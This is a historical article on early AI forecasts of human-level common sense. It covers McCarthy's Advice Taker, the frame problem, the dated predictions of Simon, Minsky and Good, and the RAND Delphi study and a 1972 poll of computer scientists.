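# Early Forecasts of Human-Level Common Sense in Machines, and How They Turned Out

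## What did "common sense" mean to the first AI researchers?

In artificial intelligence (AI), common-sense reasoning means drawing the everyday conclusions about objects, people, time and actions that almost any adult draws without training. An adult who sees a cup knocked off a table expects the cup to be on the floor and the table to be where it was. Researchers have tried since the 1950s to get computers to reason this way. During the 1960s and 1970s, some researchers, expert panels and outside critics forecast when machines would reason as well as people do, or argued that machines never would. The meaning of those forecasts depends a good deal on what the forecasters understood common sense to be.

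The American computer scientist John McCarthy gave an early account of common sense in *Programs with Common Sense* (1958), a paper for a symposium held by Britain's National Physical Laboratory that November. (The proceedings were published in 1959, and McCarthy later cited the paper under that year.) He began by noting that programmers were making headway on problems that take a high degree of intelligence in people, yet no program could carry out simple verbal reasoning that nearly everyone manages.

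### The Advice Taker and the trip to the airport

McCarthy's remedy was a proposed program, the Advice Taker. A user would improve it by making statements to it in a formal logical language, and would need to know no more about its workings than a teacher needs to know about a pupil's brain. The program would have to work out for itself what followed from each statement, and McCarthy defined common sense in terms of this ability. A program had common sense if, without prompting, it worked out "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" of what it already knew and of anything a user told it.

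McCarthy did not say how wide a class of consequences a program had to deduce, so no test could have settled when a program first met his definition. The definition also covers only deduction, not seeing or handling things.

His example was a trip. Someone sits at a desk at home, has a car at home, and wants to get to the airport. McCarthy counted sixteen premises from which the Advice Taker was to find the answer. Five give locations: the traveller is at the desk, the desk and the car are at home, and both the home and the airport are in the county. Another lets the relation "at" carry over, so that whatever is at the desk is also at home. A rule for walking says that a person can walk between any two spots in a walkable area, and a similar rule for driving adds that the car must be at the starting point with the traveller in it. The home is walkable and the county drivable. Going to a place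 puts the traveller there. The other premises state the goal and connect what a person can do with what that person should do. From these the program deduces, in roughly this order:

1. From the desk, the traveller can walk to the car.
2. From the car, the traveller can drive from home to the airport.
3. Having walked to the car, the traveller is at the car.
4. Having driven to the airport, the traveller is at the airport.
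5. So walking, for someone at the desk, brings about being at the car (from 1 and 3).
6. Driving, for someone at the car, brings about being at the airport (from 2 and 4).
7. Walking and then driving therefore takes someone from the desk to the airport (from 5 and 6).
8. The traveller wants to be at the airport, so: walk from the desk to the car.

The last line is a command, and once the program has deduced it, the program carries it out.

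McCarthy still had to explain the harder half, which was how the program would pick these premises out of everything in its memory. Running the deduction routine over all of it would take too long. He sketched a sort of filing system in which the program looks first for facts filed under wanting to be at the airport. If it finds none, it tries the more general heading of wanting to be somewhere, which holds the travel rules, and then the heading of wanting anything at all. He left the full set of search rules to a later paper.

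In *Discussion of the Paper*, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel criticized that gap. He called the ideas half-baked and asked how a machine with "countless millions of facts" in memory would find the ones that bear on its problem. He also objected to the example's conclusion, since a taxi might be cheaper or the traveller might cancel the flight. The example also left out time, though the right choice obviously depends on when the traveller has to be at the airport. He thought the argument would have to become many orders of magnitude more complex to be sound. McCarthy agreed that its complexity would have to grow, but replied that the conceptual difficulties already arose in the small example. He offered a forecast of sorts, without a date, that solving them there would make the growth easy.

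### What an action leaves unchanged

One difficulty did turn up in small examples. In his airport example, McCarthy took for granted that the car would still be at home when the walker reached it. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to write down more carefully what it takes to telephone someone by looking up the number and then dialing. They found that the conclusion did not follow from their premises, because they had not stated that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking in the phone book, or that the other party is still at home. They could add those facts by hand, but with *n* actions and *m* changeable facts, a programmer might have to write *mn* statements, each saying that some action leaves some fact unchanged. For a hundred actions and a thousand facts, that would be up to 100,000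 statements. They named this the frame problem.

Donald Michie of the University of Edinburgh illustrated common sense with the "blind hand" problem, set in what he thought was probably the simplest world anyone had seriously discussed. He took the problem from a colleague, R. J. Popplestone, and described it in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973). A robot hand that can neither see nor feel moves between two places, "here" and "there", which contain some objects. It can go to a place, pick up an object at random, and let go. Everything at "here" is red, and the task is to get something red to "there". The plan is to empty the hand, go to "here", pick something up, and go to "there".

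For a program to deduce even that, someone must first state that an object in the hand is wherever the hand is, and that no object is in both places at once. Each action then needs its own axioms. Letting go needs one axiom stating that the hand is empty afterwards, and another stating that any object at a given place before the hand lets go is still there afterwards. The second is a frame axiom, which specifies what an action leaves unchanged. The program needs it because logic alone doesn't rule out that opening the hand moves every object in the world. Picking up and going need frame axioms too. Michie judged that frame axioms made automatic deduction intractable even in this toy world, and that the need for them escalates in any nontrivial problem. Each extra axiom gives a program more steps to try, and the possible chains of steps multiply until no machine can search them all. Researchers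 call this growth the combinatorial explosion, and Michie called it the natural enemy of anyone working in the field.

Exceptions were a related problem. McCarthy and Hayes listed ways for the phone call to fail: the page may be missing, someone may have inked out the number, or the telephone system may be out of order. A programmer can write a clause for each exception, but can always think of another exception. People assume the normal case and change their minds when they have to. In *Common Sense Reasoning*, part of a 1984 lecture, McCarthy gave the example of a friend with a car. You plan to ask for a ride, drop the plan when you hear that the car is in for repair, and take it up again when you hear that it will be ready in half an hour. Ordinary mathematical logic does not allow for this, because adding a premise never cancels an earlier conclusion.

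Logicians worked on systems that do allow it, most intensively in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* counts the narrow, technical problem as more or less solved. Philosophers still argue over the wider problem of how anything with a vast store of knowledge works out what is relevant without going through the whole store. Bar-Hillel asked nearly the same question in 1958. Systems that don't use axioms can still make mistakes of this kind. *ProRAC* (November 2025) tested language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and found that they sometimes changed the state of objects that an action had nothing to do with. Newer models may do better.

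### The list nobody could finish

The frame problem is about how to write facts down. Researchers also had to decide which facts. In 1974 McCarthy tried to set out what a program would have to know to count as generally intelligent:

- events, and how they happen in time;
- the effects of its own actions, and of other people's, on those events;
- how to compare situations and tell which it likes better;
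- material objects, including where they are, how they move, what smaller objects make them up and how they come to be destroyed;
- itself, as a material object whose physical state affects what it can do;
- knowledge, and how to get it by observing, by reading or by asking someone likely to know.

Common sense also included any number of particular facts, such as what happens to an egg that lands on the floor. McCarthy offered his list only as a sample. He admitted that nobody had managed to write a complete one, and he blamed idleness less than confusion about what a general intelligence needed to know.

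Fifteen years later, McCarthy was not much happier. He wrote that the work had proved very difficult and that nobody had put the facts of common sense into a form that was "logical, plausible and reasonably general" (McCarthy, 1989). New methods for reasoning with exceptions had made the work easier since the late 1970s, and tens of people were now doing it. He had given an address on the nature of common sense in 1984 but was too dissatisfied with it to write it up. It is hard to estimate how long a job will take without being able to list its parts, and McCarthy declined to predict a date for human-level intelligence.

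### Knowledge, reasoning and physical skill

People have since used "common sense" for at least three different abilities, and a machine can have one of them without the others.

The most familiar meaning of "common sense" is everyday knowledge. In *Common Sense Knowledge*, another part of the 1984 lecture, McCarthy imagined spilling the glass of water on his podium. Everyone in the room could tell, without using the equations of fluid flow, that the glass would break almost at once and that people ten feet away would stay dry.

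Reasoning with such knowledge is different from having it, though the line between them is hard to draw. In the same lecture, *What Is Common Sense?* (1996, the date of its online edition), McCarthy tried to separate the two but conceded that he could not do so firmly, because one programmer builds in as a method of reasoning what another writes down as a fact. Brachman and Levesque (2021), in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, gave the distinction much more weight. They define common sense as the ability to make "effective use of ordinary, everyday, experiential knowledge" for practical ends. On their account, someone who can say whether a grizzly bear outweighs a wheelbarrow has shown only knowledge. People use common sense when something unexpected interrupts a routine and they quickly find the past experience that explains it or suggests what to do. Written tests, including those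 that grew out of Terry Winograd's sentences with ambiguous pronouns, require some knowledge and some ability to use it.

Common sense also included physical skill, such as crossing a cluttered room or fitting one part into another. Michie remarked that everyone is a Grandmaster at these tasks after a lifetime of practice, and so assumes they are simple. He recommended robotics research as a cure for that belief, and he rated an errand to the tobacconist as much harder for a machine than a flight to the Moon.

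Robotics researchers now have a practical reason to distinguish skill from knowledge, because when a robot puts the wrong object in a box, the fault may lie in its knowledge or its movement. Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?*, divided success at a physical task into perception, knowledge, control and environment. To keep control easy, they had robot-control models answer questions with two possible answers by placing a cube on one of two pictures. A model could contain some of the information needed for the right answer and still make the wrong move. *PAI-Bench* (2025), a video-based test, similarly separates physical common sense, which includes judging whether a scene is plausible in the real world, from working out what an agent with a body should do next.

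### What to ask of a forecast

Most of the early forecasts were about general intelligence, or adult human intelligence, rather than any of these abilities. In the poll that Michie reported in 1973, for instance, computer scientists estimated how many years it would take to get a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". Such a system would need common sense, among much else. McCarthy and Hayes called an entity intelligent if it had an adequate model of the world, could answer a wide variety of questions from it, could get more information when it needed to, and could do what its goals demanded and its physical abilities allowed. They wrote that the first task in building such an entity was to define a common-sense view of the world precisely enough for a program, and that this was itself very difficult.

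So the first step in judging a forecast is to check what it predicted. Someone who gave too early a date for adult human intelligence may still have been about right on common sense, and a machine that passes a test of everyday reasoning has not fulfilled a forecast about general intelligence. "Human level" means performance as good as an ordinary adult's, so it is also vague until someone names the task.

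A forecast's date, conditions and confidence also matter, and forecasters often left them vague. Michie wrote in 1973 that complete working models of an intelligent system, at the most primitive level, "now seem not very far off". His target was fairly clear, because he had listed seven abilities that such a model should have, including making plans, recovering when a plan fails and learning from past successes and failures, but he gave no date by which to judge the forecast.

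He was more definite about conditions elsewhere in the article, where he described a ten-year programme of research as necessary before self-directed vehicles could be sent to Mars. If nobody pays for the research, the absence of the vehicle does not count against such a forecast. Forecasts also differ in confidence, and "seem" commits a writer to less than "will". If a machine does not exist by 1985, that counts much more against a researcher who said it would than against a colleague who gave it an even chance.

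## What dates did the founders of AI give?

Most early AI researchers never published an estimate of how long it would take to build an intelligent machine. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project, found only five from before 1971 by the field's earliest scientists in a large collection. He thought it possible that most of their colleagues were more sceptical but had less reason to write about it. The famous dates come from Marvin Minsky, I. J. Good, Herbert Simon and Simon's collaborator Allen Newell. John McCarthy also gave one, but it is known only at second hand.

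### Simon and Newell's ten years

On 14 November 1957 Simon addressed a banquet in Pittsburgh held by the Operations Research Society of America, whose field applies mathematics to running organisations. He had prepared the talk with Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958).

They began with the limits of their audience's methods. Operations research could deal with a well-structured problem, which someone can state in numbers and solve by a known technique. Most of what executives decide isn't like that. An executive drafting a sick-leave policy, to take one of their examples, is searching for words. Simon said that researchers were now finding out how people solve such ill-structured problems, and had begun to program computers to do it. In the extracts that the blog Conversable Economist reprints, he went on to make four predictions for the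 next ten years:

1. A computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing.
2. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements.

None of these predictions is about common sense or general intelligence. Simon went further just afterwards, saying that machines already existed that think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" the range of problems they could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". He didn't say how many years this would take. Muehlhauser found it unclear what Simon meant, but thought that next to the ten-year predictions it sounded like a few decades.

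The remark also concerns the range of problems, and a machine could tackle every kind that people do while handling many of them badly. But that range includes everyday problems, so Simon and Newell expected machines to reason about them somehow. In their closing summary, reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019), they made the bolder claim that the new methods opened the way "to make the computer coextensive with the human mind".

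Richard Bellman, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, criticized the predictions in his *Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell* (1958). He offered a Principle of Optimism to anyone who hoped to be honoured as a prophet: "Never make negative predictions." In *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, Simon and Newell responded to what they understood to be his three charges, that the predictions were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist.

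Simon never retracted his four predictions. When the computer scientist William Rapaport emailed him to ask for a reference to the one about chess, Simon supplied it and added that he regarded all four as "a highly successful exercise in futurology". He wrote that he would make them again for the same reasons, because "some people never seem to learn" (Rapaport and Simon, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, 1998). He didn't explain what he counted as success. A computer had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years after the deadline.

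### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon made his other famous forecast in a 1960 essay, *The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?*, which he wrote for a volume marking the tenth anniversary of Carnegie Tech's business school. He wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Some sources, including RealClearBooks' *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020), date the sentence to 1965, which moves the deadline from 1980 to 1985.

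The sentence comes from a passage about which jobs people would keep, though on its own it reads as a forecast of human-level performance at every job. Simon's answer relied on the economists' principle of comparative advantage. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) explains the principle with two office workers, one of whom is better at both management and secretarial work. It may still be more efficient to give the weaker worker all the secretarial work, if the stronger one's lead is larger in management. In the same way, Simon expected machines to take over the tasks in which their lead in productivity was greatest, and people to keep those in which it was smallest. He thought people would do best in jobs that required them to deal flexibly with rough surroundings, such as some manual work and driving earth-moving equipment. They would also keep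 some problem solving that nobody had reduced to a routine, and some services that had to be provided face to face.

Muehlhauser concluded from this passage that Simon may not have been forecasting anything like human-level intelligence. But the passage probably tempers only what Simon expected for employment, and leaves his claim about machines' capability about as strong as it sounds. Comparative advantage applies even when one party is better at everything, so a person can keep a job that a machine is able to do. Simon also separated the two claims, introducing the sentence about twenty years with "technologically" and the one about the jobs people would keep with "economically".

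Simon also described what people still did better than machines in 1960. In the account Langlois quotes, people had a brain that worked as a flexible, general-purpose problem solver, they used their senses and hands flexibly, and their legs carried all this wherever it was needed, over rough ground as well as smooth. This covers much of common sense, including physical skill, and Simon expected machines to match it within twenty years. Langlois judged that the predictions in this essay held up remarkably well, "perhaps unlike" Simon's better-known ones about AI. He must have meant the predictions about the division of labour, since the twenty-year forecast is in the same essay.

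### Minsky's lifetime and generation

Minsky, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), at first gave a longer and more tentative forecast. "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence," he said in 1961, and he believed that Simon and his colleagues agreed. He was 33 at the time and lived until 2016, so the forecast had over half a century to come true. Because he said only that machines "may" surpass us, it would not have been strictly wrong even if they hadn't by then.

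At a panel discussion the same year, he thought it possible, though he doubted it, that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it only had a larger memory. He also said he would bet that the 704 could read print faster than people do, and eventually handwriting too. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, replied that these were nice bets, but asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

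Minsky was more definite by 1967, when he wrote that he was convinced "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" within a generation, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 or 30 years, he was predicting this for the 1990s. The forecast is confident but hard to test, because common sense could be one of the few compartments left outside, and Minsky did not say how much of the problem could remain once it was substantially solved.

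### The quotation in *Life*

Minsky denied making the shortest forecast attributed to him. It appeared in *Meet Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article in the November 20 issue of *Life* about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that in "from three to eight years" there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". It would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then start to educate itself and become a genius within months.

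If it is genuine, this is the early forecast that comes closest to predicting common sense in machines. Greasing a car takes physical skill in awkward spaces, and office politics takes a good understanding of what other people know and want. The forecast is also easy to check, because its eight-year deadline passed in 1978.

Minsky protested as soon as the article appeared. According to the histories Muehlhauser consulted, Minsky wrote a long rebuttal denying the quotations, and in an interview published in 1997 he called this quotation "made up". In 2016 Muehlhauser was still asking whether anyone had a copy of the rebuttal, so its exact wording is uncertain.

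Bertram Raphael, one of the leaders of the robot project, broadly supported the complaint. He recalled that SRI was switching computer systems throughout Darrach's visit and never demonstrated anything for him. He also said that many of the direct quotations were "imaginary or completely out of context". The article opens with Darrach following the robot down a corridor and watching it push a ramp up to a platform, climb it and shove a block off. If Raphael remembered correctly, Darrach never saw the scene he described as an eyewitness. Raphael could not, however, confirm what Minsky had said to a reporter at MIT.

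The article contains plain errors too. Darrach misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald", though such mistakes are much less serious than inventing a paragraph of speech. His claim about the moon damages his credibility more. He wrote that the robot, if suitably equipped and programmed, could travel there for months without a word from Earth, gathering rocks and deciding for itself to bridge crevices with planks. The historian Daniel Crevier noted that the real machine could barely negotiate straight corridors. Since Darrach exaggerated the robot's abilities this much, he might well have made a forecast date more exact than the one he was given.

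Minsky's later recollections suggest that his early forecasts were more cautious. In the 1997 interview, he recalled that around 1970 he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent system would take from four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser could find no record of Minsky repeating this before 1981, or of McCarthy giving a range of that kind before 1977. In *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*, a video recorded for Web of Stories in 2011, Minsky remembered telling the director that by 2001 computers would have very good voices but probably wouldn't understand much of what they were saying. That would be a cautious forecast for the 1960s, but Minsky was recalling it more than forty years later, when he knew how 2001 had turned out. The only firm evidence from the time is his published 1967 forecast of a generation, which is hardly cautious but is several times longer than three to eight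 years.

Other parts of the article fit badly with the quotation. Darrach reported that Shakey understood about 100 words of written English and that computers were "still in nursery school" with ordinary language. Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert had just begun a two-year effort to make a computer understand nursery rhymes. Papert told Darrach that it took a page of instructions to tell the machine that when Mary had a little lamb, she didn't have it for lunch. It would have been strange, though not impossible, for someone at that stage to promise a machine that could read Shakespeare by 1978.

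On balance, the quotation is too doubtful to count as Minsky's forecast, but it is good evidence of what readers of a popular magazine heard in 1970. Darrach also reported that other researchers found Minsky's timetable somewhat wishful, and that "give us 15 years" was a common remark, which would mean 1985. This later date has the same weakness, since it comes from the same reporter and he named none of the researchers. It is easier to believe, if only because it made his story less dramatic and Simon and Good had published dates not far from it.

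### McCarthy's reported goal

McCarthy, to whom the cautious saying is attributed, may have been less cautious earlier. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had started Stanford's AI project in 1963 hoping to build a fully intelligent machine within ten years, a goal Moravec called "then-plausible". Muehlhauser guessed, partly on this evidence, that McCarthy's early expectations were much like Simon's and Minsky's.

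The evidence is thin. Moravec was writing twenty-five years later, and a goal isn't quite a forecast, because the founder of a laboratory can aim to do something in ten years while thinking it will probably take longer. A remark McCarthy made at a conference in 2006 supports Muehlhauser's guess a little. He said that the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, the summer meeting that launched the field, had fallen short of his expectations mainly because AI was harder than he and his colleagues had thought. If he did have ten years in mind in 1963, he had good reason to revise that figure before the end of the decade, when he and Patrick Hayes encountered the frame problem.

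### Good's four dates

I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, gave more dates than anyone else and was more careful than most to say how sure he was.

Good's first forecast was in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), a report for IBM based on a lecture of December 1958. He guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half. Counted from 1959, that gives a range from about 1972 to 1989, with 1979 as the central date. His guess assumed that somebody would build one within the next hundred years. He thought this was "odds on", meaning more likely than not, which left a good deal of room for the possibility that nobody would.

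Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) gave an argument as well as a date. He noted that a baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form. He inferred that the main problem was to build a machine with the "latent intelligence" of a small lizard, an animal held back by its small brain. He thought engineers could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby for many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one, and science would then advance explosively. He guessed, "for what it is worth", that all this would happen in 1978.

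The first step assumes that what evolution took a long time to produce will also take engineers a long time, and that what evolution added quickly will be easy. Good gave no separate reason for believing this. Even if it is right, the argument gives only an order of events and their relative difficulty. It doesn't establish when an artificial lizard would be ready, and nobody had built one by 1962, so the same reasoning would fit 2078 as well as 1978.

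Still, Good recognized, as other forecasters did not, that a program could succeed at a board game without making progress on the main problem. His lizard was "totally unable to play draughts", while computers already played draughts well. He also admitted that machine intelligence might have a limit, though he thought it probably did not. If it did, people would have to be content with machines that were "merely fantastically useful" for finding information, and that translated languages and wrote music and poetry at great speed but mostly without inspiration.

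His best-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), dates from almost the same time, since he finished the first draft in April 1963. In it he judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He defined such a machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This is a much higher standard than an ordinary adult's performance, but Good didn't expect the difference to matter much. He thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost.

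Good seems to have dropped the 1978 date within about a year of publishing it. His move to the end of the century doesn't show this by itself, because someone whose best guess is 1978 can also think that the machine will more probably than not exist by 2000. But Good also wrote that the feats of people and computers working closely together "by say 1980" were likely to attract large grants for further development. If those grants were to arrive only after 1980, the machine could hardly be finished in 1978.

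In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), Good expected the ultraintelligent machine within a few decades. Muehlhauser quotes his date as about 1994, give or take ten years. That central date was fifteen years later than the one Good gave in 1959, so his expected wait had grown by four years.

### What the dates rested on

The forecasters had seen programs do things that had previously required a human mind. The most impressive used heuristic search, looking through possible steps towards a goal and using rules of thumb to skip unpromising ones. Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw had written one that proved theorems this way. In the 1957 talk Simon also mentioned a program that learned to tell the letter O from A, one that designed small electric motors to customers' specifications, one that composed music, one that played a fair game of draughts, and several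 that played chess at a basic level. He warned his audience that successful examples were "still very few".

These programs were good evidence that a computer could do more than arithmetic, but much weaker evidence about how long the rest would take. In a proof or a game, the programmer can state the starting position, the permitted moves and the goal completely, so the program only has to search, but nobody can state the sick-leave policy that way. *Life* described a program that chose shares for a trust fund and picked the same stock as a banker in 21 of 25 cases. An MIT professor had first written the banker's own criteria into the computer, so the program did not have to work out what mattered in choosing a share, even though the task sounds closer to ordinary judgment. Adding more facts and possible steps also makes the combinatorial explosion worse, so success on a small problem is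 a poor guide to a large one. In 1982 a writer for *Fortune* used the term "first-step fallacy" for the habit of treating a simple success as the first step to a practical intelligent machine.

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider was impressed by the same programs but gave no firm date. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960), he noted that a program for proving geometry theorems worked at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students and made similar mistakes. He thought it entirely possible that machines would one day outdo the human brain in most of its functions. Before then, he expected a period in which people and computers would do their best work together. He estimated from an Air Force study that this period might last 15 years, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

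Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck later recalled that the young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour, and that chess was as good a place as any to find them. These researchers thought that anyone who understood the essence of great chess would understand the core of human thought. If they were right, a predicted date for a program to win the chess championship was nearly a predicted date for general intelligence, and people could follow progress towards it by watching programs beat stronger and stronger players.

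Feigenbaum and McCorduck themselves objected to this, because many brilliant chess players are not exceptional at anything else and many brilliant people play mediocre chess. Anyone could have made the same observation in 1957. Good defended chess programs because they shed light on intelligence without being too hard to write, but he noted that a machine might sometimes beat a grandmaster using only a memorized opening trap, which he called a hollow victory. He suggested shuffling the pieces on the back row before each game so that memorizing openings would be useless.

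Even the chess dates were unreliable. When Simon and Newell gave 1967 as their date, programs could barely play the game. In 1970 Darrach wrote that the best program could already beat some gifted amateurs and would probably beat the masters in four or five years. The computer that eventually beat the champion could not deal with a spilled glass of water, so the supposed link between skill at chess and other abilities turned out to be false.

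The other hope was that people would soon understand their own thinking and could then copy it into a program. According to the writer Harvey Newquist, the earliest researchers wondered how they could build a thinking machine without knowing how people think, but at first most of them considered this a minor problem that they would solve within years. Simon and Newell had some grounds for this optimism, since they had used their theorem-proving program to predict how people would approach the same problems. *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) presented the beginnings of a general theory, meant to explain which processes people use to solve a problem and to predict how well they would do on a given task. Simon and Newell's fourth ten-year prediction, about psychology, followed from the same hope.

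But a theory of how people solve problems in logic covers thinking that they do slowly and can describe as they go, and much of common sense isn't like this. Burck (1964), in the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man*, quoted Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser of MIT, who wrote that the basis on which a man classifies what he sees is very often "unknown even to himself". Selfridge knew the problem first-hand, having co-written the program that told O from A, which Simon had offered as evidence in 1957. If people cannot say how they recognise a chair or a face, a programmer has nothing to write down, and nobody knew how many years psychologists would need to find out.

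Good wrote in 1959 that it might be possible to copy the structure of the brain without understanding it. By 1965 he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a very large artificial neural network, which would learn the meanings of words much as a child does, from reward and correction. This approach did not require a finished theory of thought, but it did require a machine with an enormous number of parts. Good tried to count them, but he used the figures to estimate the machine's cost, and his date remained a guess.

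## What did the first polls of experts predict?

Simon, Minsky and Good published the dates they predicted, but most of their colleagues didn't, so the famous forecasts may not have been typical. Between 1963 and 1973, larger groups of experts answered three surveys about future machines. One, a 1972 poll, was about when a computer would reach adult human intelligence. The other two, published in 1964 and 1973, were mostly about particular machines, some of which would need a good deal of common sense.

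### Four rounds of questionnaires

The RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, California, ran the first survey. For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) asked experts to look up to fifty years ahead in six fields: scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons.

They used the Delphi technique, in which the experts never meet. Each expert fills in several questionnaires, and between rounds the organisers send everyone a summary of the group's answers. Gordon and Helmer hoped in this way to avoid some of the usual trouble with committees, where a good talker can win a bad argument and people dislike backing down in public. There were four rounds, about two months apart. For the panel on scientific breakthroughs, they went like this:

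1. Members listed inventions that they thought the world urgently needed and could have within fifty years.
2. The organisers boiled the replies down to 49 items. For each one, members spread 100 percentage points over a series of future periods, according to how likely they thought it was to arrive in each. From this the organisers worked out the year by which each member gave the item an even chance.
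3. On ten items the members more or less agreed, so the organisers announced the consensus and asked anyone who strongly disagreed to explain why. They chose 17 of the other 39 for further questions and reworded some of them. For these, members now gave two dates, one for a 50% chance and one for a 90% chance.
4. Members saw the majority's opinion on the unsettled items, together with the minority's reasons, and gave both dates again.

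Gordon and Helmer reported the results as medians and quartiles. For example, the median date for reliable weather forecasts was 1975, and a quarter of the members gave a date before 1972 and a quarter gave one after 1988.

Some medians moved a long way between rounds. For the widespread use of drugs to change people's personalities, the median went from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983. The organisers could only guess at the cause, because they had reworded the question between rounds and different people had answered it.

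### The automation panel

About 150 people received an invitation, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants. The largest professional groups were engineers (20), physical scientists (17), mathematicians and logicians (14) and economists (12), and five respondents were writers. The outsiders who let Gordon and Helmer print their names included Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke, the physicist Dennis Gabor and the mathematician Richard Hamming, but none of the founders of AI. The printed list does not show who sat on which panel, and it leaves out RAND staff.

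The automation panel was small and its membership kept changing. It returned 10 questionnaires in each of the first two rounds, 15 in the third and 19 in the last. Only 15% of its members answered all four rounds, and 42% answered just one. Those figures fit a total of 26 people, of whom four answered every round. The figures include volunteers from other panels, so a specialist in weapons or population may have helped set the date for household robots. One respondent complained that he would rather have one expert's opinion than the opinions of several experts diluted by a crowd of incompetent guessers.

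Gordon and Helmer drew most of this panel's medians as bars on a chart and printed exact years for only a few. But they listed the items in order of median date, so the median for any item listed between two with printed years must fall between those years.

| Development | Median | Quartiles, where printed |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic translator with correct grammar | between 1974 and 1979 | |
| Widespread automatic decision-making in industrial and national planning | 1979 | 1977 and 1997 |
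| Automated interpretation of medical symptoms | between 1979 and 1990 | |
| Widespread use of robots for refuse collection, housework and sewer inspection | between 1979 and 1990 | |
| Machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | 1984 and 2000 |
| Automated highways and adaptive autopilots for cars | between 1990 and 2010 | |
| Direct link between a brain and a computer that extends a person's intelligence | 2010 | 1985 and 2600 |

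The panel expected a grammatical translator within about fifteen years. The separate panel on scientific breakthroughs, whose question did not mention grammar, expected automated translators in the first half of the 1970s. Correct grammar is a modest requirement, because a grammatical sentence can still mistranslate the original. By 1973 Michie was calling language interpretation "the graveyard of many well-financed projects". He blamed the assumption that a machine could translate a text without understanding what it was about. If he was right, translation required a large part of common sense, though the panel had treated it as one of the easier items on the list.

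The order of the robots and the IQ machine is also odd. The panel expected robots to be doing housework on a large scale by the time a machine could do very well on a written test, and probably sooner. Housework takes physical skill, which Michie thought people underrate, and these experts seem to have underrated it. They were more cautious about cars, but that item also included automated highways, so some of them may have been thinking of how long it takes to rebuild roads.

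### From "intelligence on earth" to an IQ score

In the second round, the automation panel estimated when computing machines would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". Gordon and Helmer then replaced this question with one about a machine that "comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150". The median answer to the new question was 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025.

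For the last round, they added that "comprehend" meant only the ability to respond to questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. The median moved to 1990 and the quartiles to 1984 and 2000. Some members had argued for a date within twenty years, but their argument assumed that researchers would by then have solved other unsolved problems, such as generalised pattern recognition.

Gordon and Helmer presented this item as an example of what they had hoped careful wording would do. They had a point, because vague questions can make people who agree appear to disagree. One respondent remarked that people who agreed completely about the technology might still give dates at opposite ends of the range, simply because they had read the question differently. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a later paper on this kind of work, proposes judging forecasts by how well they separate genuine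 uncertainty from the avoidable kind.

By that standard the rewording only partly succeeded. It removed a vague phrase but made the task much easier, because a machine that answers printed questions doesn't have to find its way around a kitchen or notice that a guest is upset. The score of 150 is far above an ordinary adult's, yet an IQ test samples only a small part of what an ordinary adult can do. The panel's forecast of 1990 therefore applies to a test, not to common sense or human-level intelligence in general.

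### Sixty-seven computer scientists

The poll that Michie published in 1973 did ask about general intelligence. In 1972, sixty-seven computer scientists from Britain and the United States, who worked on machine intelligence or something close to it, estimated how long it would take to build a system as intelligent as a human adult. Muehlhauser gives the split as follows:

- 27% expected it within 20 years, so by 1992;
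- 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, so between 1992 and 2022;
- 42% expected it to take more than 50 years.

(The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.) The median answer was therefore between 20 and 50 years, but the most common answer was more than 50 years.

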